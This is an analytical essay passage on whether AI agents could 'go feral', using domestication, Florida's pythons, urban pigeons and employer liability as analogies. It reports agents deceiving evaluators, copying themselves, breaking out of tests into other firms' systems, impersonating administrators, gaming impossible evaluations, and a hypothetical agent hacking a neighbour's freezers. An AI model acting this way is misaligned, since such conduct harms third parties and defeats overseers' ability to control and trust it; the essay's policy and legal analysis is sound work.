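Friederich and Boudry rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that natural selection comes in degrees. He places populations in an imaginary "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure such things as how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' features and how far success depends on those features rather than on luck. Bacteria competing in a flask, a textbook case of natural selection, lie in one corner of the space. A population in which survival is mostly luck lies far from that corner, even if it meets Lewontin's minimal conditions.

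Friederich and Boudry argue, in an abstract that Boudry reprints in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more it is directed from above by intelligent agents. Engineers change a model to fix a fault, while mutations arise regardless of what an animal needs. In the wild, a trait spreads if it helps its bearers leave descendants, but in a kennel it spreads if the breeder likes it. The conditions for selection hold in both places, but selection can favour opposite temperaments. A dog that fights over food might leave more puppies than its rivals in the woods and none in the kennel.

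Friederich and Boudry doubt that even a ruthless market will produce selfish AI, because the companies that build AI, and the customers and regulators they answer to, mostly want helpful, obedient systems. Boudry thinks this pressure has worked so well that models are annoyingly cautious and flattering. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he compares them with dogs, whose breeders have strongly selected against attacking people. He acknowledges that people bred pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals, so domestication makes an animal gentle only if the breeder wants it gentle.

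Boudry defines domestication as control over who mates with whom. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Control over mating is narrower than control in general, because a cat may come home for every meal and still have kittens nobody planned. An agent could similarly do all the work its operator gave it while starting copies the operator never asked for, so checking whether it does its job is a poor way to find out whether anyone controls its reproduction.

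Friederich and Boudry conclude in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger to human societies if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. Hendrycks and Müller's group would agree.

### Whether the market counts as a breeder

Müller's group objects that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, and hobbyists, customers and competitors all influence which versions spread. The group thinks this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that dogs and crops never had a single breeder either. Thousands of medieval farmers made their own choices, often without much thought, and still produced domestic animals and crops. He adds that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type.

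Boudry seems right that selection by many breeders is still selective breeding. His point that breeders have different tastes is weaker, because a single breeder could produce a dangerous agent. If that agent can also copy itself, the other breeders' preference for harmless ones doesn't matter.

The group's second objection is that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, or a criminal may select for whatever gets past a spam filter. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, as cigarettes do, but he attributes the harm to the people who wanted those traits, and says it would be silly to claim that poodle genes manipulate us through our liking for fluffy dogs.

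A less clear case is a man who runs a thousand fake social media accounts, each operated by an agent with slightly different instructions. Every night the platform's filter deletes the accounts it detects, and every morning a script replaces them, using slightly changed copies of the survivors' instructions. The man wants accounts that last, so by Boudry's reasoning he is breeding the agents. But he never looks at an individual agent, and the filter determines which ones survive. If agents that lie to moderators last longer, lying will become common even if he never thought of it.

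Both sides' definitions treat two kinds of control as one, and the man has only one of them. Like a breeder, he can stop the reproduction, in his case by switching off the script. But he doesn't choose which traits the reproduction favours, and in that respect the case is closer to Tierra. Boudry would be right to say that the accounts aren't feral. Müller's group could fairly reply that the traits the accounts accumulate are the ones that would be most useful to them if the man lost control of the script.

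The same distinction applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it on fixing software bugs and solving programming puzzles. Müller's group thinks such systems are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, and that the scores largely determine which agents have offspring. He is surely right about this system, because people control both the selection criterion and the reproduction, and the agents stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

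The group's best objection is that developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other animals. People bred livestock for fleece and milk, and a sheep with a better fleece is no harder to keep in a field. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades, until no grandmaster can beat them, and are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence and has to come from a programmer or from long blind selection.

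The chess example shows that a system can have ability without ambition, but it is a poor test of control because a chess program can only choose moves. The PNAS group's worry doesn't require ambition. A sheep that had learned to open gates would be hard to keep in even if it only wanted grass. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles would be hard to restrict for the same reason, whatever its task.

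### Breeding what the tests can't see

Breeders select animals by phenotype, meaning how they look and behave. In the *Reply to Boudry*, Müller's group argues that people will have to select complex AI systems the same way, because they can't read the systems' workings directly, and that such tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that breeders managed this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

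Rare failures matter more when an agent does a very large number of tasks. If a developer tests an agent 3,000 times and sees no failures, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. An agent that failed once in 2,000 tasks on average would have about a 22 per cent chance of passing that test. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail about 500 times a day.

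Deception makes the problem worse, but the two sides disagree about whether models really deceive. Müller's group says they already do. Boudry says that a model trained on human writing will produce lies where the situation calls for them, just as it will declare undying love in a romance. *Instrumental succession*, another 2026 paper, similarly explains apparent self-preservation in models as imitation of human behaviour in the training text. Boudry thinks real deception requires something at stake. A moth whose wings mislead birds passes on more of its genes, but a released model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

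That last claim looks too strong. If a model behaves well only when it seems to be under test, developers are more likely to release it and build its successor from it. The model doesn't have to want this any more than the moth does. Boudry's better argument is that developers retrain models they catch deceiving people, so deception has been a disadvantage. But this applies only to the deception they catch. The sweep of the 10,000 copies had the same weakness, and here the developers do both the sweeping and the breeding.

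Müller's group thinks the origin of deceptive behaviour matters little, because a system that deceives people gains leverage over them either way. Boudry partly agrees, granting that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

### How near it is

Boudry's letter called the group's view of how close the danger is "overstated". The group's reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other machines and copied themselves there. According to The Brighter Side of News, the same group had written in April that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. Copying is only part of what a feral population needs. The group admits that evolution did not produce this ability, but says that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

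A reader of Boudry's second essay objected by citing a real incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident counts against the view that agents must evolve in the wild before they can escape. It is not evidence of a feral population, because the agents came from a developer's own test and had no lineage outside it.

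The time available after an escape depends partly on how many generations AI agents would need to evolve a desire for dominance, and Boudry gives different figures. In one essay he says this takes thousands of generations of blind selection, unless somebody programs the desire, and in the other he speaks of millions of rounds. If an agent needed an hour to copy itself and start work, 5,000 generations would take about seven months and a million would take 114 years, so the two figures support quite different policies. He assumes blind variation in both. If Müller's group is right that AI could direct its own changes, it would need fewer generations.

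The April paper also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry thought the comparison unfair, because the ancestors of the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have supervised AI throughout its history. The group replied that their point was that people knew how such viruses reach humans and could have regulated the routes. Boudry doubts that virologists would agree. His original point is fair, since the first feral agents would be descended from systems that people had trained to be useful. One of his readers similarly remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails. Even so, domestic animals have often established themselves in the wild, although Gering and colleagues note that domestication can leave them less able to thrive there.

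### If some agents did go feral

Boudry expects some agents to go feral eventually, through accident or deliberate release, and agrees that they would be very hard to eradicate. But he doesn't expect a catastrophe. He thinks the closest comparison is computer viruses, some of which rewrite their own code to evade antivirus software. Defenders have caught up each time, well before a virus had infected every computer. He thinks well-behaved AI would hunt down feral AI in the same way, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

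Müller's group prefers the comparison with cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen. These microbes poisoned much of the life that existed before them simply by spreading. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds in its release that AI and people use many of the same resources, so an efficient replicator would eventually divert some that people need.

Which comparison fits depends on whether feral agents would need people. A parasite that kills off its hosts dies with them, and agents living on rented or stolen machines would depend on the people who keep those machines running. Cyanobacteria did not depend on the organisms they poisoned. As long as people build the chips and run the power stations, Boudry's parasite comparison seems the better one, though feral agents could still harm people whose machines they infect. Boudry acknowledges that early humans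 are an exception, since they wiped out several species of large animal. He answers that feral AI would face competition from domesticated AI, whereas mammoths had no comparable help against humans.

### What to control

Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents from getting loose, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing them. Müller's group wants much more, proposing human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself, records of where adapters and merged models came from, routine tests for deception, licences and staged releases. They think reproduction must stay under complete, central human control.

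Some of this follows from their answer to the question about markets. If many people modifying a published model already amounts to ecology, then a hobbyist who merges two models is part of the problem, and regulating what he does makes sense. If he is instead a breeder, the priority is to stop agents that copy themselves without him. Central control would also be hard to reconcile with publishing model weights.

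The group defends these measures with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm. Boudry thinks the principle has a bad record and blames it for many deaths caused by opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. However, he accepts the case for caution when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. Since he supports the ban anyway, the principle matters mainly for the licensing and record-keeping.

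In *Evolving AI* (The NESS, 2026), the neurologist Steven Novella reports a recommendation that developers run evolving systems only in a sandbox until they understand the results. He wonders whether a system prone to deception might get around this by behaving well until somebody let it out.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They would assess five properties of any system built around an agent:

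- whether it can start new instances by itself
- whether instructions, memories or code persist and pass to later versions
- what produces variation, such as rewriting or merging
- what selects among the versions, including market success and evading detection
- what the agent can reach, such as cloud computing or other people's systems

This is a better question to put to a company than whether its agents are feral. The man's fake accounts would raise concerns on all five counts while he was still in charge, when they would be easiest to deal with. But the thresholds Rana and Singh suggest, such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment and independent logging of risky actions, don't define how much variation or selection is too much.

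A more informal scheme, posted online in 2026, grades agents from "domestic" to "feral". A domestic agent works for a person or company. An agent at the middle stage manages its own memory, accounts and money but still has an owner. A feral agent has nobody who owns or supervises it. The scheme is easy to understand, and it distinguishes supporting oneself from having no owner. But it doesn't cover strays that can't support themselves, and it leaves out reproduction, the central issue in the dispute between Boudry and Müller's group. Under this scheme, a dead man's trading program that pays its own bills would be feral even if it had never copied itself.

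## Removing or living with animals that nobody owns

If an agent got loose and nobody could trace its keeper, a lawsuit would achieve little, and somebody would still have to deal with the agent. People faced with ownerless animals have either hunted them down or accepted that the animals were there to stay and tried to limit their numbers.

### Pythons and abandoned robots

Burmese pythons are large constrictors from Southeast Asia that Americans bought as pets. Some owners in southern Florida released theirs or let them escape, and the snakes now breed across most of the region. In *Python Hunting* (2025), Kerri Lynn Stone and Joshua Stone argue that lawmakers should learn from this before people start abandoning machines that run on AI. She is a law professor in Florida, and he is a practising lawyer and general counsel to an AI security company.

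The Stones write about robots rather than software, and they count as a robot any device that uses AI to act on the physical world without supervision, from a military drone to a thermostat. Their examples include a driverless taxi that keeps collecting fares and buying power after its last owner has abandoned it, and a robot mower that keeps cutting the grass after the family has moved away. Both machines would be strays. The pythons are wild, but they resemble the taxi in that somebody was once responsible for them or their ancestors.

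The Stones accept that a lawsuit can deal with some of the harm if a robot has a traceable, solvent owner or an insurer. They are more interested in cases like Florida's, where nobody knows who released the first snakes and no hobbyist could have paid for the damage. For such cases they propose:

- licences for the inventors of risky machines, for each design, for manufacturers, and for the people who import or own the machines
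- a tag on each risky machine, so that an official who comes across it can tell what it is and who owns it
- criminal penalties for releasing a dangerous machine without control over it
- kill switches, and materials that wear out so that the machine eventually stops by itself
- a bond for each machine to pay for any damage, and a licence fee held in escrow for whoever has to catch it
- bounties for trained hunters who capture or destroy abandoned machines

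Under the proposal, an agency would also decide when a machine counts as abandoned. It could ask the registered owner to give the machine an instruction. If the machine didn't carry it out in time, the owner would have failed to show control.

### What python control has achieved

People have removed and reported almost 28,000 wild pythons in Florida since 2000, according to the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission (FWC, 2026). Paid contractors have removed more than 19,000 since 2017. They earn an hourly wage plus a fee for each snake, which is higher for longer snakes. The state also runs a public hunt. In 2026, its 907 participants removed 280 pythons in ten days, and one man caught 96 of them.

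Python removals have sped up. The Washington Examiner's *Florida removes unprecedented number of invasive pythons in 2025* (2025) quotes a spokeswoman who put removals at roughly 1,600 to 3,000 a year from 2017 to 2024. FWC's *Governor Ron DeSantis Highlights Success of Everglades Python Removal Program* (2025) reports that one FWC contractor programme removed 1,022 pythons between May and July 2025, up from 343 in the same months of 2024, after FWC brought in a private company to help.

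Nobody can tell from these figures whether there are fewer pythons, because nobody has a reliable count. The US Geological Survey's *How many Burmese pythons inhabit southern Florida?* gives a conservative estimate of "tens of thousands". Popular Science's *Hunting for Burmese pythons is best done in the dark* reports that some scientists think there could be 100,000 to 300,000. Guzy, Falk and colleagues, in *Burmese pythons in Florida* (2023), a review by researchers from agencies, universities and conservation groups, call the ranges that circulate in the popular media unsubstantiated. They think the only rigorous attempt to estimate the snakes' density is a simulation based on how often pythons cross roads. It suggested there were about 8,000 pythons in Everglades National Park in 2017.

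Without a count of the pythons, a rise in removals could mean more pythons, more hunters or better hunting. Guzy and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine whether the paid programmes are working. They also suggest that removal could increase the population, since the remaining snakes have more to eat. A closed population of smallmouth bass ended up larger after people removed more than 50,000 fish over seven years, mainly because there were more young fish.

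The main difficulty is finding the snakes. In 59 surveys along a canal, the chance of spotting any particular python was between 0.01 and 1.46 per cent per survey. If surveys are independent, a 90 per cent chance of finding a given snake would require about 157 surveys at the higher rate and about 23,000 at the lower rate. In another study, researchers put ten radio-tagged pythons in an outdoor enclosure smaller than a football pitch, and people walking through it had less than a 1 per cent chance of detecting each one. Hunters mostly search from roads, but about 97 per cent of the national park's python habitat is more than a kilometre from one.

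Hunters also tend to find snakes that are too small to breed. Around two-thirds of the pythons that contractors measured were shorter than two metres, roughly the length at which they start to breed. Large females are easier to find by following a "scout", a male with a radio transmitter that leads researchers to other snakes in the breeding season. Guzy and colleagues cite a cost of about $11,000 per python for one scout project, compared with $298 for contractors driving along roads, though some scout programmes are much cheaper. Local 10's *Slithering success* (2026) reports that a conservation group using scouts in Collier County removed 177 pythons and 4,100 eggs in one season. The group's biologist said this was suppressing local reproduction and hoped that removals would decline over time. A decline would be good evidence of suppression if the group kept searching just as hard.

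A USGS summary of the review says eradication across the landscape isn't possible with existing tools. The Stones themselves call the fight "a losing battle". Florida's record is therefore a weak argument for bounties, though it supports the Stones' case for acting earlier.

### Would the proposals have worked?

Florida didn't require a licence to own a Burmese python until 2008, although scientists had recognised a breeding population in 2000 and the first confirmed python in the region in modern times was killed on a road in 1979. The Stones can fairly say that nobody tried their approach in time.

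Even an early licence requirement might not have prevented Florida's wild population of Burmese pythons. Importers brought more than 127,000 live Burmese pythons into the United States between the late 1970s and 1994. Guzy and colleagues think the most plausible origin of the wild population is the release of a relatively small number of pets before 1985. If so, the population would have formed even if almost every owner had behaved responsibly.

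Robots that can't reproduce are a much easier problem. A licence that prevented nine abandonments out of ten would cut the number of stray taxis by nine-tenths, whereas a tenth of the snakes might still have been enough to found a population. The Stones do imagine robots building other robots, but a taxi company's strays would only increase when somebody abandoned another taxi. In this respect the python is a better comparison for self-copying software than the machines they write about.

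Their remedies, however, suit robots better than software. A robot can carry an identification plate, and a hunter can bring the robot to an office and collect a fee. Anyone who can edit a runaway agent's files might be able to remove its tag. A bounty for each captured copy would reward people for making copies, and it would be hard to tell whether someone had caught a copy or made it. Florida limits this problem with animals by paying only contractors it has selected. For software, it would make more sense to pay people to find the weakness that lets the copies in.

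A ban on release is worth having but hard to enforce. Nobody has identified the people who released the first pythons. A severe penalty might also discourage owners from reporting an escape when the report would be most useful. Between 1995 and 2000, people recorded only 11 pythons in the national park. Observers generally assumed each was an isolated escape, which is partly why it took so long to recognise a breeding population. A law on agents could reduce the penalty for operators who promptly reported an escape, so that investigators could look for a pattern.

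Bonds have a similar weakness when the thing they cover can reproduce. At $298 a snake, a bond of a few hundred dollars would have paid to remove one python near a road, but not thousands of its descendants. The cost of recovering a robot taxi is much easier to predict, so a bond for one could be realistic.

The test of control is the proposal that transfers best to software. The dead man's trading agent would fail it immediately, because nobody could send the instruction. An even simpler rule would let an agent's permission to run expire unless its owner renewed it, since the cloud host could then stop the agent without tracking down the owner. Expiry doesn't help if copies are already running elsewhere. An agent could pass the Stones' test by obeying promptly while its copies ignored everybody. The Stones acknowledge that kill switches may fail against a system that has "evolved" to avoid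 them.

### A right to stay

Donaldson and Kymlicka, who proposed the category of liminal animals, oppose exterminating animals that nobody owns. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they argue that all animals with subjective experience have basic rights, such as the right not to be killed for human convenience. What else people owe an animal depends on its relationship with human society. Domesticated animals should be citizens, because people brought them into society and made them dependent on it. Wild animals should be left to run their own communities on their own territory.

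Liminal animals fit neither arrangement, because they live in cities but mostly avoid people and don't want to join human society. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose making them "denizens", like people who live permanently in a country without becoming full citizens. A denizen has a secure right to stay, so a city shouldn't treat its pigeons as invaders. But the city doesn't have to feed them or take them to the vet, and the pigeons don't have to learn the rules a pet dog learns.

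The argument for the right to stay is that these animals have nowhere else to go. Pigeons and house mice have adapted to living among people, and a mouse dumped in a distant forest would probably die. Residents can still put up netting and lock away their rubbish, but they can't assume that the animals don't belong there and can therefore be removed without further justification.

In *Cosmozoopolis* (2013), the philosopher Alasdair Cochrane argues that an animal's rights should follow from its interests, and he objects to making them depend so heavily on which group it belongs to. A rat and a pet hamster may suffer equally from the same illness, and it seems arbitrary to entitle only the hamster to treatment because people domesticated its ancestors. Donaldson and Kymlicka can reply with a comparison from their book. All the passengers getting off a plane have the same human rights, but only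 some have the right to settle in the country or vote there. This shows that membership can matter, though it remains difficult to say what a sick rat is owed.

A right to stay is harder to defend when an animal harms other animals. The Stones quote an estimate that raccoon and opossum numbers have fallen by 99 per cent in the Everglades, where pythons prey on them. The pythons live in marshes, so they are not liminal, but a feral cat in a city kills birds that have as good a claim to live there as it does. The right is easiest to defend for an animal like the pigeon, which mostly makes a mess.

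The argument rests entirely on the animals' interests, so an AI agent could be a denizen only if it had interests too, meaning that things could go well or badly for the agent itself, as being cold or frightened is bad for a pigeon. Being good at tasks isn't enough, and nobody has established that any present system has interests.

The agent would also need an interest in staying where it was. Eviction is bad for a mouse because the mouse loses its home and probably its life. If somebody saved an agent's weights, instructions and memory before stopping it, they could start it again on another machine, perhaps with no loss to the agent. It might then make sense to give the agent a right not to be deleted but no right to remain on somebody else's server. If an agent had made a thousand copies of itself, it would also be unclear whether it was one denizen or a thousand.

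The Stones consider whether society might one day have to keep conscious abandoned machines in captivity until they stop by themselves, and they suggest that "we don't go there". They argue that robots shouldn't gain a special status just because they can mimic human intelligence. This is reasonable, but Donaldson and Kymlicka don't base rights on intelligence either, so the Stones' argument wouldn't rebut them if a machine could suffer. Florida wants to be rid of its pythons, which aren't considered especially intelligent, but it still requires hunters to kill them humanely.

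### Cutting off the food

City governments mostly tolerate pigeons without granting them any rights, because killing them doesn't work for long. Between 1961 and 1985 people in Basel killed about 100,000 pigeons, but the population stayed at around 20,000. *Regulation of the street pigeon in Basel* (Daniel Haag-Wackernagel, 1995) describes how the city then ran a campaign that persuaded people to stop feeding the birds, and set up supervised lofts where staff removed eggs. The population fell by about half in a little over four years. Because staff were also removing eggs, it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to reduced feeding.

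Senar, Montalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons*, tried to persuade residents of two Barcelona districts to feed pigeons less, and did nothing in a third district for comparison. Pigeon density fell by 40 per cent in the first two districts and didn't change in the third. Some pigeons were also culled, but the researchers attributed the fall mainly to the reduction in food.

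Culling alone tends to fail because it leaves the food in place. A city square that can feed 200 pigeons can still feed 200 after half are shot, so the survivors breed and others fly in. *The rate of recovery of decimated populations of brown rats in nature* (Emlen, Stokes and Winsor, 1948) reports much the same in Baltimore, where rats that survived a purge bred back towards their earlier numbers. Closing bins and blocking holes in walls reduces the number of rats a street can support.

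Removing animals' food can drive some of them elsewhere. Bino, Dolev and colleagues (2010) reduced the food waste around villages in Israel (*Abrupt spatial and numerical responses of overabundant foxes to a reduction in anthropogenic resources*). Fox numbers there fell quickly, but some of the foxes had moved rather than died. A village that locks its bins may therefore send some of its foxes to neighbouring villages.

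Cutting off food works for pigeons because people supply most of what they eat. It isn't practical against Florida's pythons, which eat wild animals. An agent with no keeper would be more like a pigeon, since it would have to run on somebody else's computer.

### Food and shelter for software

An unowned agent's food would be whatever keeps it running: money, computing credit, electricity, or access to a model over the network. Its shelter would be any machine or account whose owner wouldn't notice or object to it running there. Examples include a server that nobody has updated for years, a cloud account opened by an employee who has since left, and a server rented from a hosting company that doesn't ask who its customers are.

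Most measures against such an agent are therefore routine. A company can close unused accounts, make passwords expire and cap what any account may spend. A cloud provider can check who is paying and stop machines that nobody claims. Under Weinstock's proposal, a bank's website would similarly refuse agents without a collar. The bank could keep strays out without finding or counting them, so it would avoid the difficulty that has defeated the python hunters.

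It would also help with the Stones' taxi. Their proposals mostly concern identifying, disabling or catching the taxi, but it also has to buy power with its fares. If charging stations refused vehicles without a current registration, it would stop within a day or so. The Stones imagine a future in which power is so abundant that machines can have it free. That would help abandoned robots keep running, much as open bins help stray animals survive.

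Cutting off an ownerless AI agent's resources would probably be harder than starving pigeons, for two reasons. People feed pigeons out of kindness, and in Barcelona enough of them agreed to stop. An agent might support itself by selling work that people want, such as cheap translation, and its customers would have much less reason to stop paying. They might not even know that it had no owner. An agent could also steal what it needed, though good security would make that harder, just as solid walls make it harder for rats to get food.

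The measures burden everyone else. People with good reasons to rent a computer anonymously, such as a dissident running a news site, could no longer do so if every host demanded identification. Small companies would have to spend time on old accounts that had never caused them any trouble. Many of these precautions are still worth taking because they also keep out human thieves, and nobody has to determine first whether the intruder is feral, stray or under somebody's control.

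The foxes' response is likely to be a bigger problem online than it was around the villages, because an agent could move to a host in another country in minutes, while a fox has to walk to the next village. One strict provider would mainly protect itself, so reducing the total number of unowned agents would require most large hosts, and the companies that process their payments, to adopt similar rules.

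## The view that the animal comparison misleads

Bounties for pythons and a right to stay for pigeons are useful ideas for AI only if agents are enough like animals. Some lawyers think agents aren't, at least as companies use them today. They would compare an agent that answers a company's customers or pays its bills with an employee, because it is doing a job.

The law already has a rule for employees, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). If a van driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, the cyclist can claim from the driver's employer, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. The rule belongs to the law of agency, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes as dealing with three parties: a principal, an agent who acts for the principal, and a third party whom the agent deals with or harms.

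Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that respondeat superior suits AI better than any alternative. Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, would make whoever controls an AI system pay for the harm it does, even without proof of carelessness. She starts from the fact that the system has no money, so a victim who won a case against it would get nothing. A court therefore always has to look for the person or company behind it.

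### Why not a dog, a toaster, a slave or a person

Lior grants that the comparison with animals is appealing because, like an animal, an AI system is unpredictable and operates alongside people without fully communicating with them. But she thinks sorting systems into wild and domestic is arbitrary. People trained every AI system for some task, so in a sense all of them are domesticated, yet even a system with an innocent purpose can behave unpredictably. She also thinks the sorting achieves little, because the rules for wild and domestic animals both lead to strict liability.

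That last argument is too hasty. A dog's keeper isn't strictly liable until he knows the dog is dangerous, so whether the law classes an animal as domestic or wild decides who bears the loss from a first bite. The objection that the classification is arbitrary is fairer, since the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another.

Her most important objection is that people build AI systems to do things for them, whereas animals have needs of their own that make them unpredictable. A cow that breaks a fence to reach its calf is acting on its own need, not the farmer's purpose in keeping it, while an agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task may be trying to do exactly what its operator asked.

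She rejects the other comparisons for different reasons:

- **Products.** An American victim has to prove that the product departed from its design, that a reasonable safer design existed, or that the warnings were inadequate. Lior thinks software rarely departs from its design, and that nobody can easily show a safer alternative when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. A company can meet the duty to warn cheaply, with a long list of warnings. She would still let a victim who could prove a defect sue for it.
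- **Slaves.** Some writers point to Roman law, which let slaves run businesses while limiting what their masters stood to lose. Lior replies that agency law can do the same without a comparison that much of the public would reject.
- **Electronic persons.** A European Parliament report suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have a legal status of their own and be responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected. Lior thinks the idea is premature, and she worries that a society that gave machines duties would find it hard to refuse them rights.

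The comparison with employees has problems too. An employee agrees to be hired and can resign. A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law, says that a computer program can't be an agent and is only an instrument of the person using it. Lior notes that the comment describes programs "at present" and wants it amended.

*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about respondeat superior, which depends on the employer's ability to control the employee and on the employee's legal status. An AI system has no such status, and the company may not have had enough control over it. The company could therefore profit from the system's independence and cite that independence to avoid liability. Lior's rule would probably need new legislation or a court willing to extend existing law, as would an animal rule for agents.

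### Two ways to spoil a fishmonger's stock

Suppose a company uses an agent to keep down the electricity bill at its cold store. The store shares a supply with the fishmonger next door, and the company pays a higher rate when their combined use passes a limit. One night the agent breaks into the computer that controls the fishmonger's freezers and switches them off to stay under the limit. By morning the fish has spoiled.

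In another version, the agent uses the fishmonger's computer to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. The computer crashes, the freezers stop, and the fish spoils just the same.

If a human manager had switched off the freezers to save the company money, the company would probably have to pay. Courts ask whether an employee was acting within the scope of employment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites an older American test, under which conduct is outside the scope if it differs in kind from what the employer authorised, goes far beyond the authorised time or place, or has too little to do with serving the employer. The manager's break-in might differ in kind from what the company authorised, but he was trying to serve the company. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal can be liable even when an agent departs from instructions.

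If the manager had mined cryptocurrency for himself, the company would probably not be liable, unless it had supervised him carelessly. Lawyers call this kind of departure from the job a frolic. A detour is a smaller departure, after which the employer can expect the employee to return to work.

*Acting with AI* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. Once an agent has abandoned any plan its user endorsed, the user is no longer liable for what it does. The developer is liable instead, under strict product liability, because it built a system that could depart from the plan and included no reliable safeguard to prevent this. The fishmonger would therefore claim compensation from the developer for the mining.

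Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, takes the opposite view. She writes that AI agents "have no frolics to engage in", because people gave them all their purposes. She also writes that the principal is liable even if the agent is misaligned with its task. In her earlier article she described the typical problem as "excessive loyalty". One of her sources describes robots that tried to reach through their heads when asked to touch their left ear with their right hand.

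Excessive loyalty describes the switched-off freezers well. It also fits some of what happened in 2026. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's agents had test tasks that were effectively impossible and looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. Excessive loyalty fits the mining badly, because the company wanted a lower electricity bill and the agent used somebody else's computer for something unrelated.

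Lior has a better argument for the same result. A human employee is responsible for what he does outside work, so the fishmonger could sue the manager who mined in his own time. An AI agent is never off duty and can't pay damages, so the usual reason for excusing the employer is missing, even when the agent wasn't serving anybody.

The cold store company might not have to pay alone. Lior identifies the principal by asking who was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system, and if several parties qualify, the victim can recover the whole loss from any of them. She discusses a security robot that ran over a small child at a shopping centre. The centre sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it, so it would normally be the principal. The designer would share the liability if it had known of the malfunction and failed to update the software.

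The developer might therefore pay for the mining under either theory. The theories differ most if the developer is bankrupt or a court won't call the ability to drift a defect. *Acting with AI* excuses the user, so the fishmonger could then end up with nothing. Under Lior's rule, he could still claim against the cold store company.

*How to Count AIs* points out that when nobody could practicably have prevented the harm, making the principal pay deters nothing. Lior would answer that liability without fault affects how much people use an agent as well as how carefully they use it. A company that had to pay for spoiled fish might decide that using an agent to lower its electricity bill wasn't worth the risk.

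A keeper's liability doesn't depend on whom the agent was trying to serve. Under the dog rule, the company would pay in both versions if it knew that agents like this one break into other people's computers. Otherwise, the fishmonger would have to prove negligence in both. Under the tiger rule, the company would pay in both versions regardless of what it knew. Lior rejects the comparison with animals, but her own rule is much like the one for tigers.

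A rule that ignores motive has an advantage when motives are hard to establish. Suppose the agent appears from its records to have been mining to pay the electricity bill. A court applying the ordinary rule for employees would have to decide whether that counts as serving the company, but a court applying a keeper's rule would not.

### Who disappears behind the word "rogue"

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and many headlines said the agents had gone rogue. Some commentators objected that the word "rogue" draws attention away from the people who set up the tests.

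Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), by a scholar of technology law, argues that only humans go rogue, and that the headlines create the impression that the companies could have done little. The scholar says that software with a fixed goal and no specified limits will try every option, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable makes a similar complaint in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026). He thinks the word gives companies a scapegoat and distracts regulators from enforcing strict liability. Tenable sells security products and would benefit from the tighter controls he recommends, but his objection to the word could still be right.

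Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait and obscures important issues. He still takes the incidents seriously, describing agents that impersonated a website's administrator and others that invented human identities to deceive a software maintainer. He also reports in his headline that worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

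The computer scientist Cal Newport gives the most detailed argument in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* In the systems that caused trouble, a program describes a hacking task to a language model and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out the answer, reports the result and prompts the model again, sometimes for days without anybody checking. Newport thinks a language model produces plausible text, and that a plausible plan may break rules any junior engineer would understand. Developers train models further to discourage bad answers, but he considers this training too crude to teach human norms.

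He therefore blames the design. Tesla's driving software, DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold and Meta's Diplomacy-playing system Cicero choose their actions in other ways, and nobody fears that they will go rogue. These comparisons are imperfect, because AlphaFold has no hacking tools and nowhere to escape to. "Unpredictable" also seems an incomplete description of agents that, according to The Indian Express, divided up the work and shared discoveries.

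But Newport's conclusion that the companies are to blame doesn't depend on his theory of language models. He compares the companies to somebody who straps a weedwhacker to a dog to see whether it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, nobody complains that the dog has gone rogue, because the mistake was strapping the weedwhacker to it. That would still be the mistake even if the dog had planned to damage cars.

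### The reply from animal law

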